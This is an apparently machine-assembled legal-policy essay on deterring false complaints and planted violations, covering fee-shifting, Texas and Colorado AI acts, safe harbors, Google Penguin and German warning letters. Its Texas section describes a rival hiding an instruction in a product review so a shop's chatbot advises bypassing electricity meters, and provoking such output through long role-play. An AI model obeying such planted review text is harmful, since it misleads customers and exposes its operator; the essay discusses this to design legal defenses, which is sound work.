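Without the appeal, 72% of the hosts' mistakes were wrong removals, and uploaders became less likely to object as the game went on. With it, uploaders appealed in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, won 58 times, and final outcomes improved by a statistically significant amount. The threat of paying led to a statistically significant drop in wrong first decisions only on easy mazes, where more care could help and hosts' accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. On hard mazes, accuracy stayed at about 55%.

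Most of the gain therefore came from the appeal body correcting mistakes, and Fiala and Husovec had programmed it never to make any. If it had been right only four times in five, and the students had behaved the same way, the 90 appeals would have corrected about 46 wrong decisions and overturned about 6 right ones. The net gain would have fallen by almost a third, from 58 to 40. That is still a real improvement, but drafters should expect less than the experiment's figure.

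The game had no complainant, so it shows that fee-shifting can make uploaders fight back but not whether it discourages false complaints. Real uploaders may also stay silent for reasons the game left out, such as fear of the complainant's lawyers or of retaliation by the host. Students looking at mazes for a few tokens only roughly represent a company's legal department. Even so, the experiment is the most direct evidence available on this part of the design, and it supports making the host pay when it loses.

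The EU's proposal for the DSA contained the idea on which Fiala and Husovec based their test, and it would have made the outside bodies' decisions binding. The final Article 21 kept the fee rule but made the decisions non-binding, so a platform can lose, pay the fee and leave the material offline. A drafter who borrows from the DSA should make the decisions binding for commercial material and let either side go to court afterwards.

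### What heavy penalties do to real victims

Penalties and identity checks also frighten honest people, and victims of intimate deepfakes have the most reason to be frightened. Suppose a woman finds that a former partner has posted a fake nude of her. If the law sets a $25,000 penalty for false complaints, the complaint form warns her of it before she can submit. She knows the image is fake but may be unable to prove it, and she cannot afford a lawyer to tell her how a court would rule. Her former partner can threaten to sue her for a false complaint unless she withdraws it. He may well lose, but she would still have to defend the suit. If the law also requires her to submit her passport, she may reasonably fear that he will get hold of it.

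Such a penalty can also deter honest complainants more than liars. Suppose an honest complainant sees a 1% chance that a court will wrongly disbelieve her, while the authorities have a 0.1% chance of catching a liar abroad. With a $25,000 penalty, the expected cost is $250 for her and $25 for him. Doubling the penalty doubles both figures, so hers is still ten times his. A company that complains for a living can treat $250 as a business expense, but an individual victim may decide to live with the image rather than risk the penalty.

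Evidence on uploaders supports the same conclusion. Goldman, a law professor, found sending a counter-notice stressful even though he was sure he was right, and he thinks most people who understand the risks might rationally give up. In the Tilburg game, uploaders objected to 20% of removals in the early rounds and 12% in the later ones, after learning that objecting rarely helped. Neither observation concerns deepfake victims, but people with more to fear are probably at least as sensitive to risk.

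This argument rules out a single penalty for every complaint, but it does not justify exempting a furniture company that accuses its competitor. The company can get legal advice and insurance, and it stands to profit from a lie. A drafter can therefore apply the fixed penalty to complaints about commercial material and to anyone paid to complain.

For intimate images, the law could exempt the person in the picture from financial penalties but keep them for impostors, such as a rival performer who pretends to be the model. A model who agreed to publication and later denies it is a harder case, but a photographer with a signed release can have the picture restored, and the host can refuse the model's further requests about the same pictures. Fining the model would recover little money and would deter many people who never agreed to publication from complaining.

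The exemption should also cover the cost of defending against retaliatory lawsuits. If an uploader sues the person in the image over her complaint and loses, the uploader should pay her legal fees.

### Telling error from malice

Malice here should mean knowing that the complaint is false, not hostility toward its target. A furniture maker may detest its competitor and still be right that the competitor's certificate is fake. The Waltham ruling is sensible on this narrow point, but the judge left out that a strong motive to lie is a good reason to examine more closely whether the complainant believed the complaint.

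Courts seldom have a confession, so a statute should list facts from which they may infer knowledge. China's Supreme People's Court listed such facts in its 2020 guidelines for marketplace disputes, including forged proof of ownership, false expert opinions, failure to withdraw a notice after learning that it was wrong, and repeated wrong notices. A statute should also list demands for money. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (Goldman, 2026) describes one of the California cases about counter-notices, in which an uploader allegedly asked the copyright owner for $9,000 and warned that YouTube might penalize the owner's channel. The judge counted this as evidence that the uploader did not believe his own counter-notices. The Dog Book's vendor allegedly offered to withdraw his complaints in return for 30 hours offline, which no genuine copyright owner would want.

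Repeated false complaints are weaker evidence of lying when they all come from the same mistake. If honest senders are wrong 5% of the time, the chance that five independent complaints are all wrong is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. But complaints from one sender are rarely independent. The Waltham station complained about fifteen clips because of a single opinion about fair use, and if that opinion was wrong, it was probably wrong all fifteen times. A court should count separate decisions, and should ask whether the sender continued after somebody explained the mistake. For large senders, it should consider the error rate as well as the total, because a company that sends a million notices with an error rate of 0.1% will send 1,000 wrong ones without any bad intent.

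The complaint form can make the later inquiry much easier by asking what the complainant checked and when, in addition to requiring the declaration about competing with the target. An answer such as "I bought the heater and looked for the laboratory's mark" gives investigators a specific factual claim to check.

The consequences can then rise with the evidence. A complainant who makes an isolated mistake and corrects it when told would owe nothing. A complainant who didn't check the claim would pay the target's provable loss, at least where the complaint was commercial. A complainant who forged a document, impersonated somebody, lied about competing with the target or tried to charge for withdrawing the complaint would owe the greater of the fixed minimum and double damages, and the person who hired the sender would owe it too. That last rule would matter most in the dog-book case, because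 the unidentified client presumably has a business to lose.

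## Safe harbors, good-faith defenses and limited sanctions

Penalties for false complaints deter only senders who can be identified. When the sender can't be identified, an innocent target has to rely on the liability rule itself for protection. A safe harbor or good-faith defense can excuse the target, a cure period can give it time to fix the problem before anyone seeks a penalty, and a modest sanction can leave the adversary with little to gain. Companies that caused or ignored the deception will try to use the same protections.

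Texas put most of these protections into one short statute, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reports that the first version of the bill would have required impact assessments and bias testing. After industry and the Trump administration pushed back, its sponsor filed a shorter bill in March 2025 that bans certain intentional uses of AI.

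### What the Texas act forbids

Suppose a heater shop runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions and reads the shop's product reviews. A rival could plant a violation by hiding an instruction in a review that makes the chatbot advise customers to bypass their electricity meters, which is theft. The rival could also provoke a violation by questioning the chatbot for hours until it gives the same advice.

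The enacted text, in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025), forbids developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to" encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The shop had no such aim, so both attacks fail. But they would also fail if the shop had ignored ten customers who reported the advice.

The ban on systems that make illegal sexual deepfakes is narrower still, because it applies only to a developer or distributor whose "sole intent" is to produce or distribute them, or to help others do so. The maker of an undressing app could add a tool for previewing swimsuits and argue that the app has a second purpose. Lawyers at Sidley Austin conclude in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) that the act's bans cover deliberate design choices, and that proving a harmful result from a general-purpose tool will not be enough.

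The act does not ban fake reviews or false advertisements. Texas pursues those under its older Deceptive Trade Practices Act, which requires less proof, as Driscoll notes. In October 2026 the state's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly misleading Texans about ChatGPT's safety. The petition has one count under the deceptive-trade law and one under a children's online safety law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). As of June, Driscoll had found that nobody had been sued under the AI act.

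Because the Texas act requires intent, its defenses add little protection. If a drafter copied them into a law with a "should have known" standard, defendants would rely on them far more, and their gaps would matter more.

### When somebody else misuses the system

The act bars courts from holding a defendant liable if another person uses the defendant's AI system "in a manner prohibited by this chapter". Read literally, this protection may not cover a violation that a rival provokes. The chapter prohibits developing, deploying and distributing certain systems, and a rival who types prompts into somebody else's chatbot does none of these. A rival who plants an instruction in a review may not be "using" the system at all.

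A court could read the defense more generously, to cover any misuse. That would protect the shop, but also the operator of the undressing app, because customers make all the pictures. The act has no exception for a company that encouraged the misuse or knew about it and kept serving the customer.

A drafter can avoid both results by describing the misuse directly. The defense could apply only when someone deliberately got around reasonable safeguards and the company neither encouraged that use nor kept serving a customer it knew was doing it.

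### Violations the company finds itself

The act also excuses a defendant who "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or any other person who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines set by state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk

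The defense is sensible, because a company that could be punished for what its own tests reveal has a reason not to test. It also protects the heater shop if the shop finds the planted review or the rival's long conversation while testing the chatbot. Even the rival's complaint could help the shop, since it may count as feedback from someone who believes a violation occurred.

However, the act does not require the defendant to fix what it finds. A careless company could commission one adversarial test, file away the results and change nothing. The act also sets no time limit and does not require the company to discover the violation before the attorney general does. A company could argue that a letter from the attorney general is feedback from somebody who believes a violation has occurred. A court would probably reject that argument, but the drafter could have ruled it out by requiring the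 company to discover the violation before any official notice, and could also have required repair within a fixed time.

The defense also fits badly with the rest of the act. Companies rarely need to discover violations they intended, so a defense based on discovery makes most sense for accidental violations, which the act mostly does not punish.

### The link to the NIST framework

The framework in the fourth item is a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. Texas accepts the most recent version, so the standard can change without a vote in the legislature. The act also accepts any other "nationally or internationally recognized" framework, but it does not specify who has to recognize it.

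Lawyers already disagree about what legal protection companies get for compliance. Jackson Walker's law firm summary, *Texas 89th Legislature*, treats substantial compliance with the NIST guide as a complete defense on its own. The statute ties this defense to a violation that the company discovers through internal review. Driscoll writes that companies that follow the framework or find violations through testing get a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning that a court assumes they were careful until someone proves otherwise. But the enacted text gives that presumption to everyone, and it has little effect because the main bans do not depend on care.

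A shop under attack can use its compliance with the framework to show that it took risks seriously before the rival appeared. But a large manufacturer has staff to document its compliance, while a small shop that rents its chatbot from a vendor probably doesn't, so the defense will often protect the attacker better than the target. A careless company can also comply on paper, because following a risk management process does not prove that the chatbot's answers are true. Compliance should therefore count as evidence of care, and a record of ignored warnings should outweigh it.

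### Sixty days to cure

Before suing, the Texas attorney general must send a written notice that identifies the provisions at issue, then wait 60 days. The attorney general cannot sue if, within that time, the company fixes the violation and states in writing that it has done so, documented the fix and changed its internal policies where necessary.

An uncured violation costs $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers it curable and $80,000 to $200,000 if it doesn't. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. Breaking a promise made in the written statement costs another $10,000 to $12,000.

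The cure period greatly reduces what a rival can gain from planting or provoking a violation. The shop deletes the review, blocks the trick, sends the statement and pays nothing. The rival may still cause some trouble, because a complaint through the attorney general's website can lead to a demand for information about the system's purpose, training data, performance and safeguards. The complaint form is for consumers, and the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) excludes people acting for a business from its definition of a consumer, but a competitor's employee who pretends to be a customer would be hard to detect through a web form.

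The same 60 days can be profitable for a company that broke the law on purpose. Suppose a banned system earns $5,000 a day. Its owner can run it for 59 days after the notice, collect another $295,000, then shut it down and owe nothing. Since most of the act's bans require intent, the cure period mostly benefits people who acted deliberately. The act also doesn't limit how often a company can use it.

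The act makes the attorney general wait 60 days before bringing any action under it, including one for an injunction, even when the violation cannot be cured. It sets a higher penalty for an "uncurable" violation but doesn't define the word. Sixty days is far too long when a service is producing sexual images of real people.

### Colorado's narrower cure period

On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a law that replaced the state's 2024 AI act before it took effect and substituted a 60-day cure period for the act's affirmative defenses, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The law firm summary Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that clearer duties reduce the need for defenses. That is a good argument for giving companies specific tasks where possible, since a company can check in advance whether it has posted a notice but not whether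 a court will find that it took reasonable care.

Colorado's new law governs automated decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. It excludes advertising and content moderation, so it can serve as a model for wording but does not regulate deepfakes or fake reviews. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

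| | Texas | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets 60 days to cure | Everyone | Companies whose violation the attorney general thinks can be cured |
| Exceptions | None | Knowing or repeated violations |
| Misuse by others | A defense if another person uses the system in a prohibited way | A developer is liable for discrimination only if a customer used the system as the developer intended, marketed or configured it |
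| Records | No general duty to keep them | Three years |
| End date for the cure period | None | January 1, 2030 |

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does not guarantee a cure period to the owner of a deliberately unlawful system, which closes the worst gap in the Texas act. But its exception for repeated violations does not require knowledge, so a rival who plants two violations might make an innocent company lose its cure period. A drafter should count a violation as repeated only when the company had already received notice of the problem and could reasonably have prevented it, but did not.

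Colorado's test for misuse is also better than the Texas one, because it depends on what the developer did. If it applied to the heater shop's chatbot, a customer's question about safety would be an intended use, but fifty messages of role-play designed to produce a crime would not. The developer of an undressing app could not rely on terms of service that forbid undressing people, because advertising the app for that purpose would make that an intended use. The test is less helpful for a general-purpose assistant, whose developer markets it for almost everything.

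The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads Colorado's cure period as delaying only civil penalties, but the act requires notice before "any enforcement action". A new law should therefore state plainly that a regulator may seek an urgent order to stop serious harm during the cure period.

Colorado will require its attorney general to report every January, starting in 2028, how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to meet them. The reports would show whether companies use the time to fix problems, but the reporting duty expires with the cure provision, so there may be only two.

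### Protection for hosts that moderate

Hosts need a different protection because they have to decide what to do with other people's material. In the United States, the part of Section 230 discussed so far covers what users post. Section 230(c)(2) also protects a host that voluntarily and in good faith restricts material it considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the material is lawful.

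Competitors have tested the limits of "otherwise objectionable." Enigma Software, a security company, alleged that its rival Malwarebytes had programmed its product to flag Enigma's programs as threats. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held that the phrase does not cover software that a company blocks for anticompetitive reasons. Drafters should write that limit into any good-faith defense, since many marketplaces sell their own products next to those of the sellers they police. Such a marketplace could use a planted violation as an excuse to remove a competitor.

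Under Article 7 of the DSA, which offers more limited protection, hosts do not lose their liability exemption solely because they search for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. This avoids the penalty for moderating that the Prodigy ruling created in the United States. But what a host learns by searching can still count against it, so it may lose its exemption for an unlawful item that a moderator wrongly approves. Article 7 also does not bar an uploader's claim over a wrongful removal.

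Neither provision specifically protects a host that examines a complaint and reasonably rejects it. In the United States, the rest of Section 230 often protects such a host, but not against the kinds of claim it excludes. New laws can widen this gap in protection, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act did by protecting only good-faith removal.

### Protecting a reasoned refusal

Suppose 10% of the complaints a host receives are valid, and each lawful post is worth $10 to it. Deleting every reported post without review costs the host an average of 0.9 × $10 = $9 per complaint.

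Suppose one complaint in ten concerns an unlawful post, and a reviewer can examine each complaint for $5, always recognizes lawful posts, and catches nine out of ten unlawful ones. The host would then wrongly keep an unlawful post in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of complaints. If each mistake brought the TAKE IT DOWN Act's maximum fine of $53,088, the expected fine would be about $531 per complaint, bringing the total cost of review to about $536. If the law protects the host only when it removes posts, the host will delete every post that draws a complaint.

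A defense for reasoned refusals changes this result only if hosts can rely on it. Let f be the chance that the defense fails. Review costs less than deletion when

5 + 531 × f < 9

so f has to be below about 0.75%. A defense that fails once in a hundred cases would still leave the host better off deleting. With a $1,000 fine instead, the expected fine before the defense would be $10 per complaint, and review would pay as long as f stayed below 40%. Lowering the fine for an honest mistake can therefore do more for lawful posts than perfecting the wording of the defense.

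To use the defense, a host should have to show that a person considered the facts in the complaint, that the host answered by the deadline with specific reasons, and that a reasonable reviewer could have reached the same conclusion. It should lose the protection if it ignores new evidence or keeps the material up after a court or appeal body rules against it.

A host that profits from fraud will try to satisfy this requirement with a standard letter. Regulators can catch that by sampling refusals, since a letter that never mentions the laboratory named in the complaint shows that nobody checked it. Victims would also be worse off when a careful host honestly misjudges a fake advertisement, because they would eventually get it removed but would get no damages from the host for the delay. That outcome is too harmful for intimate images, which is one more reason to hide them before the review.

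### How much the sanction gives the adversary

Even good defenses will sometimes fail, and the size of the sanction then determines how much the adversary gains. In the earlier example, taking a shop offline for ten days diverted $200 of profit a day, and a complaint cost $50 and had a 50% chance of success. Suppose the shop has 40 equally popular listings, so each accounts for $5 of that daily profit.

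| Sanction | Adversary's expected gain before any penalty |
|---|---|
| The host removes one listing for ten days | 0.5 × 10 × 5 − 50 = −$25 |
| The host suspends the whole shop for ten days | 0.5 × 10 × 200 − 50 = $950 |

The same complaint loses money for the competitor who files it if it leads to the removal of a single item, but makes money if it leads to an account suspension. Removing the item is therefore a much safer automatic response than suspending the account, for both false complaints and planted violations.

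### Google stops punishing sites for spam links

Google made this kind of change to its search engine in 2016. Links from other sites help a page rank higher, so some site owners bought links from junk pages. On April 24, 2012, Google announced Penguin, a system to combat such spam, and said it expected the system to affect 3% of searches. Davies explains in *A Penguin's Tale* that Penguin lowered the rank of an entire site if it had bad links. The owner had to ask other sites to remove the links, list the remaining ones in a "disavow file" so that Google would ignore them, and then wait for Penguin's next update. The wait for the 2016 version lasted more than a year.

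Anyone can link to anybody else's site, so a competitor could buy thousands of junk links to a rival's site and wait for Google to impose this penalty. Search consultants call this negative SEO. SEO, or search engine optimization, is the business of improving a site's rank.

Google launched Penguin 4.0 on September 23, 2016. In a Facebook exchange published by Search Engine Roundtable, Google's Gary Illyes said the new version "devalued" spam instead of "demoting" sites, meaning that Google would keep junk links from affecting a site's ranking. The system ran continuously and could act on single pages. A site that had relied on bought links could still fall in the rankings when those links stopped counting, but it faced no further penalty from Penguin. If the system worked as Illyes described, a rival who bought junk links to hurt a competitor would gain nothing.

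The evidence that it worked comes mostly from Google. Illyes and Davies gave no figures on how often Penguin had punished innocent sites or what happened to those sites afterwards. A week after the launch, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2016), Illyes wrote that Google still had not seen a real example of negative SEO. Either there were no attacks for the change to prevent, or Google could not recognize them and so could not have known whether the change stopped them.

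Davies thinks that attacks did work, since Google would not otherwise need a disavow file. The file's existence is weak evidence, because owners who had bought links themselves also needed a way to disown them. He has a stronger argument when he complains that Google's staff gave conflicting advice about whether the file was still necessary.

Some of the old risk remained. Illyes warned that Google staff could still penalize a site by hand if they saw somebody systematically trying to spam. Junk links from a well-funded rival could look like such an attempt.

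Some consultants worried instead about helping spammers. Search Engine Roundtable reported conference speaker Sha Menz's view that a real-time system would let spammers test their tricks faster. Milder sanctions can also make cheating profitable. Suppose a fake review costs a seller $10 and brings in $30 if nobody detects it. If the host only deletes the fakes it finds, and finds half of them, the seller makes 0.5 × 30 − 10 = $5 per review on average. Deletion alone deters the seller only if the host catches more than two-thirds of the fakes.

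Penguin is therefore a plausible model, but there is little evidence for it. Canceling the benefit of suspicious material protects a framed business without anyone having to find out who paid for the material, and a heavier sanction can wait until there is evidence that the business paid for or ordered it. This works best when the material's only effect is an advantage that the host can cancel, such as a higher rank or a better star rating. Removing a sexual deepfake does not undo the harm it has done, so the person who made it should also face a penalty.

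### Closing the accounts of repeat infringers

The DMCA works in the opposite way for copyright. A host keeps its safe harbor only if it adopts and reasonably implements a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". The statute does not define a repeat infringer. In 2018 the Fourth Circuit held, in an earlier case against the internet provider Cox, that the term is not limited to people a court has found liable. Hosts therefore have good reason to count complaints.

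Suppose a host closes a shop's account after three successful complaints, and each false complaint costs $50 and has a 50% chance of success. An adversary needs six complaints on average, which cost $300. If the adversary gains $200 a day while the shop spends 60 days trying to get its account back, it gains $12,000 in total.

Simple strike counts are also unfair to large sellers. If one listing in 1,000 draws a mistaken but successful complaint each year, a shop with 10,000 listings will get about ten strikes a year without doing anything wrong, while a shop with ten listings will almost never get one.

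A law on AI-generated deception could still require hosts to deal with repeat offenders, because some sellers open shops only to cheat people. A strike should count only after the account holder has had a chance to answer, and only if evidence beyond the material's location connects the holder to it. Several complaints that rest on the same mistake should count once, and the host should consider strikes as a share of the seller's listings. Before closing the account, the host could limit new uploads or hold payments. If the host finds that the account holder paid a review seller, one strike may be enough to close the account.

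Even this approach would let some guilty sellers keep selling longer, because hosts often cannot connect a seller to the fake reviews on its page. Hosts would still remove the fakes each time, which would limit what the seller earns from them.

### Fines per violation

Per-violation fines have a similar weakness, since an adversary may be able to choose the number of violations. Suppose a law used the Texas penalties without the intent requirement, and a rival got 100 false answers from a chatbot. If a court treated each answer as an uncurable violation, the minimum fine would be $8 million (100 × $80,000), even if no real customer saw the answers.

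The unit of violation matters just as much in ordinary enforcement. Texas is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026). The maximum would be $200,000 if the court counted 20 misleading statements, but $10 billion if it counted a million Texan users. Drafters should therefore define what counts as one violation in the rule itself.

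A better rule for AI output would count each underlying fault as one violation and raise the fine according to how many real customers the fault misled and how long the company left it unrepaired after learning of it. Answers that the complainant or an associate drew out would prove the fault but not increase the fine. The law should also drop minimum fines for careless first violations, so that a court can impose a small penalty on a shop with one faulty chatbot. But if a company sells deception, the fine should at least exceed its profits.

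A court order against a company can matter more to its competitors than a fine. Texas also wants a court to make OpenAI bar minors from ChatGPT, according to Smalley, and some of those users would presumably go to other chatbots. A judge weighing a complainant's evidence should know who would benefit from such an order, though that benefit is not a reason to refuse the order if the danger is real.

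### Conditions that keep a safe harbor honest

A safe harbor should depend on steps that an honest company can take before any dispute and that a dishonest company would find hard to fake afterwards.

| Condition | What the company must do | Whom it keeps out |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Keep complaints, decisions, system versions and any disputed conversation for a fixed period | Companies that blame a rival without evidence |
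| Response times | Answer supported complaints by the deadline, and repair a repeatable fault within a set time | Companies that find a fault and do nothing |
| Tests | Ask the system ordinary customer questions before release and after major changes, and keep the failures | Companies that avoid looking |
| No inducement | Never advertise, configure, pay for or coach the unlawful use | Undressing apps whose terms forbid undressing people |
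| No knowing help | Stop serving a particular customer once it knows that the customer is using the service to deceive | Companies that ignore a fraudster because he pays |

The last condition goes further than *Cox v. Sony*, which would protect a provider that knew and did nothing.

Colorado's records rule is a useful starting point for logs, since it lists version identifiers and changelogs. The Texas act has no such rule, and Driscoll warns that a company with no documentation has only 60 days to build its defense. But keeping every customer conversation for three years would create a privacy risk. A developer could keep its test results and any conversations that drew complaints, and delete routine conversations after a few months.

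Companies will also make flattering claims about their tests. According to Chambers, Texas settled in 2024 with Pieces Technology, a healthcare AI company that had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. The settlement required the company to disclose how it defined such figures. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test answers without a severe error. A law should therefore require companies that rely on a test to publish the number of runs, the kind of questions asked and the definition of a failure.

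An adversary can exploit the conditions of a safe harbor, such as a deadline for reviewing complaints. A small host that can review 50 complaints a day would need 40 days to clear 2,000 that arrive in one night. If one missed deadline ended its protection, a rival could flood the host with complaints, hide among them one about a violation the rival had planted, and then sue over that violation. The deadline should pause for complaints that arrive in unusual numbers, as long as the host deals with the most dangerous ones first. A host that misses the deadline on one item should lose protection for that item only. But a company that encourages unlawful use should lose the safe harbor for every claim arising from that use.

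## Who may sue: competitors, private plaintiffs or public authorities

A safe harbor helps a business after somebody has accused it. A drafter can also limit who may sue. If an advertisement falsely claims that a space heater has passed a safety test, the law could allow suits by competing heater makers, by customers, or only by a public authority such as a state attorney general.

A competing maker is often the first to notice a false advertisement, as with complaints to hosts. It loses sales while the advertisement stays up, so it will pay a lawyer to fight a false claim that cost each customer only $60. But the prospect of winning sales also gives it a reason to accuse an honest rival.

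Letting accusers collect money gives a rival more reason to fabricate a case. Suppose a rival spends $300 planting fake reviews and preparing a case, and has an even chance of winning a fixed award of $5,000. Its expected profit is 0.5 × $5,000 − $300 = $2,200, even if no customer switches shops.

### Germany's warning letters

For more than a century, Germany has relied mainly on competitors and business associations to police advertising. Under its Act against Unfair Competition (UWG), a competitor normally begins with an *Abmahnung*, a formal warning letter that describes the violation and asks the recipient to sign a promise to stop, with a contractual penalty for each repetition. If the recipient signs, the dispute usually ends. Otherwise, the competitor can ask a court for an injunction, which may come within days. When the warning is justified, the recipient normally pays the competitor's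 legal costs. Ottofuelling (2022) describes warning letters, urgent injunctions and lawsuits as routine in the car trade.

The system costs taxpayers little, and many disputes end without a judge. But cost recovery also makes letters profitable for senders who don't care about the violation. Suppose software finds 1,000 online shops with a mistake in their legal notices. Each letter costs €20 to send and demands €600, and 30% of the shops pay. The sender makes 1,000 × (0.3 × 600 − 20) = €160,000, and collects more from any shop that signed and later repeats its mistake.

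Germany's parliament tried to stop abusive warnings in 2013 by reducing the amounts on which lawyers base their fees. In the papers on the next reform, the *Gesetz zur Stärkung des fairen Wettbewerbs*, the government said that signs of abuse had kept growing and that warnings sent mainly to earn fees and penalties were unacceptable. The lower house, the Bundestag, passed the reform on September 10, 2020 (Raetze, 2020). The bill combined stricter rules on who may sue with smaller financial incentives, more transparency and easier counterclaims.

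Section 8c of the amended act, in Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz gegen den unlauteren Wettbewerb* (2004), lists facts from which a court should presume abuse in case of doubt:

- The claims mainly serve to collect costs or penalties.
- A competitor pursues many violations of the same rule, and either the number is out of proportion to its own business or somebody else seems to carry the financial risk.
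- The sender sets an unreasonably high value for the dispute, which raises the legal fees.
- The sender demands an obviously excessive penalty.
- The promise that the sender demands obviously goes beyond the violation.
- The sender splits a complaint into several letters or proceedings without a good reason.

An abusive claim fails, and its target can recover the cost of defending against it. Section 13 also stops competitors from charging for warnings about missing information or labels online, and about data-protection violations by companies with fewer than 250 employees. For a first warning of either kind, a competitor can't demand a contractual penalty from a business with fewer than 100 employees (University of Mainz, *Skript UWG 2024*, 2024, chapter on penalties).

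In the example, sending the 1,000 letters would now lose €20,000. A competitor who wants a misleading notice corrected can still demand a correction at its own expense. Business associations can still charge for their letters, but now only if they have at least 75 member companies and a place on a public list.

### Did the reform work?

There appears to be no official count of warning letters sent before or after the reform. The letters are private, and senders do not have to register them. Surveys of shop owners exist, but owners who have just received a letter are more likely to take part.

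Even the scale of the original problem is disputed. Ottofuelling (2021) argues that the courts saw very few abusive cases, citing a judge's review of 404 unfair-competition decisions by the Cologne appeals court. The article comes from the Wettbewerbszentrale, an association that sends warnings itself. The review is still evidence about lawsuits, but it leaves out any shop that pays €600 to avoid one. If 1,000 shops received abusive letters and ten took their cases to appeal, the court would see 1% of the problem.

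The reform also targeted people who send warning letters for money, so its tests would miss sabotage. A large furniture maker could plant fifty fake reviews on a small rival's site, then send the rival one accurate warning letter and charge a normal fee, which would match none of the listed signs.

Older German rules help more here. A company that obtains an urgent injunction without a valid claim must compensate the target for the loss it caused, even if the company acted honestly. German courts also accept evidence from test purchases when the tester behaves like an ordinary customer, but they treat the purchase as abusive if the tester only wanted to trap the competitor or used improper means. A drafter could apply the test-purchase rule to a rival who questions a chatbot.

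### Data protection and AI labels

Competitors in the EU may also be able to enforce laws that do not mention them. A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon, and a competing pharmacist sued because customers had not expressly consented to the use of their health data. On October 4, 2024, in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), the CJEU held that the GDPR does not stop national law from letting competitors sue over GDPR breaches as unfair commercial practices. It reasoned that these suits add to individuals' own remedies. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling in March 2025 and sided with the competing pharmacist.

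Together with *Russmedia*, this makes planted violations possible. A marketplace could place a forged advertisement containing somebody's sensitive data on a competing site, then sue the site for publishing it without a check. The site would have a good defense if it could prove who placed the advertisement. Otherwise it might face an injunction, although under the UWG a small site would not have to pay for the warning letter.

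Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires businesses that publish deepfakes to disclose that AI generated or altered them. Public authorities enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Anyone may complain to the authorities, but the AI Act gives competitors no right to sue.

A German competitor would instead rely on section 3a of the UWG, under which breaking another law can count as unfair competition if that law is also meant to regulate conduct in the market. A duty to tell shoppers that a product video is synthetic seems to fit, and *Lindenapotheke* suggests that the AI Act need not mention competitors for them to sue. But that ruling concerned a different law, and no higher court appears to have settled the question. If competitors can sue, a court would also have to decide whether the ban on charging for warning letters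 about missing online labels covers AI labels. Drafters can avoid this uncertainty by stating in the law whether competitors may enforce a labeling duty and who pays for their warning letters.

### False-advertising lawsuits in the United States

The Lanham Act, the US federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a business sue over false or misleading statements in a competitor's advertising. The Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that the plaintiff must show harm to its sales or reputation, which excludes ordinary consumers. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), the Court allowed a juice maker to challenge a rival's label even though a federal agency also regulated such labels. Part of its reasoning was that competitors know their market in more detail than regulators do.

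A successful plaintiff can obtain an injunction and money, including the defendant's profits. In exceptional cases the court can also award attorneys' fees to whichever side wins, so a company that sues without a serious case risks having to pay the defendant's fees.

The Lanham Act is harder to exploit than a rule triggered by publication alone. The plaintiff has to connect the false statement to the defendant's own advertising, so a seller who neither wrote nor ordered the reviews on its page has a good defense. Courts also require that the statement reached a meaningful part of the buying public, and a single answer that a rival coaxed out of a chatbot probably doesn't meet that test. Hosts can also invoke Section 230, because the Ninth Circuit held in the Enigma case that the statute's exception for intellectual property does not cover false-advertising claims.

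A judge can also refuse relief to a plaintiff with "unclean hands", meaning one whose own misconduct is closely tied to the claim. This defense would defeat a rival who planted the evidence, if the defendant can prove it. A new statute should keep it and let the defendant obtain the host's account records early in the case.

### The sham-litigation test

A target might also sue its accuser for abusing the courts to suppress competition. American law makes this very difficult, because the Constitution protects the right to petition the government, which includes filing lawsuits.

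*Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993) set the test for whether a lawsuit is a sham. Eight film studios sued the owners of a Palm Springs hotel for copyright infringement because the hotel rented movies on videodisc to guests, who watched them in their rooms. The owners brought an antitrust counterclaim, alleging that the lawsuit was a sham meant to restrain competition. The studios lost their copyright case, but the Supreme Court rejected the antitrust claim too.

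Under the test, a lawsuit is a sham only if it is objectively baseless, meaning that "no reasonable litigant could realistically expect success on the merits". The court considers whether the plaintiff meant to use the litigation process itself to hurt a competitor only if the lawsuit is that weak. The law on hotel movies was unsettled when the studios sued, so their motives didn't matter. A target that shows the lawsuit meets both parts of the test must still prove an antitrust violation.

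The test is sensible for ordinary disputes, since many honest plaintiffs dislike their competitors. But it lets a large company file a lawsuit with a 20% chance of winning, mainly to use up a small rival's money. It also gives little help against planted and provoked violations, because the fake reviews exist and the chatbot did give the false answer, so a lawsuit about them will rarely look baseless.

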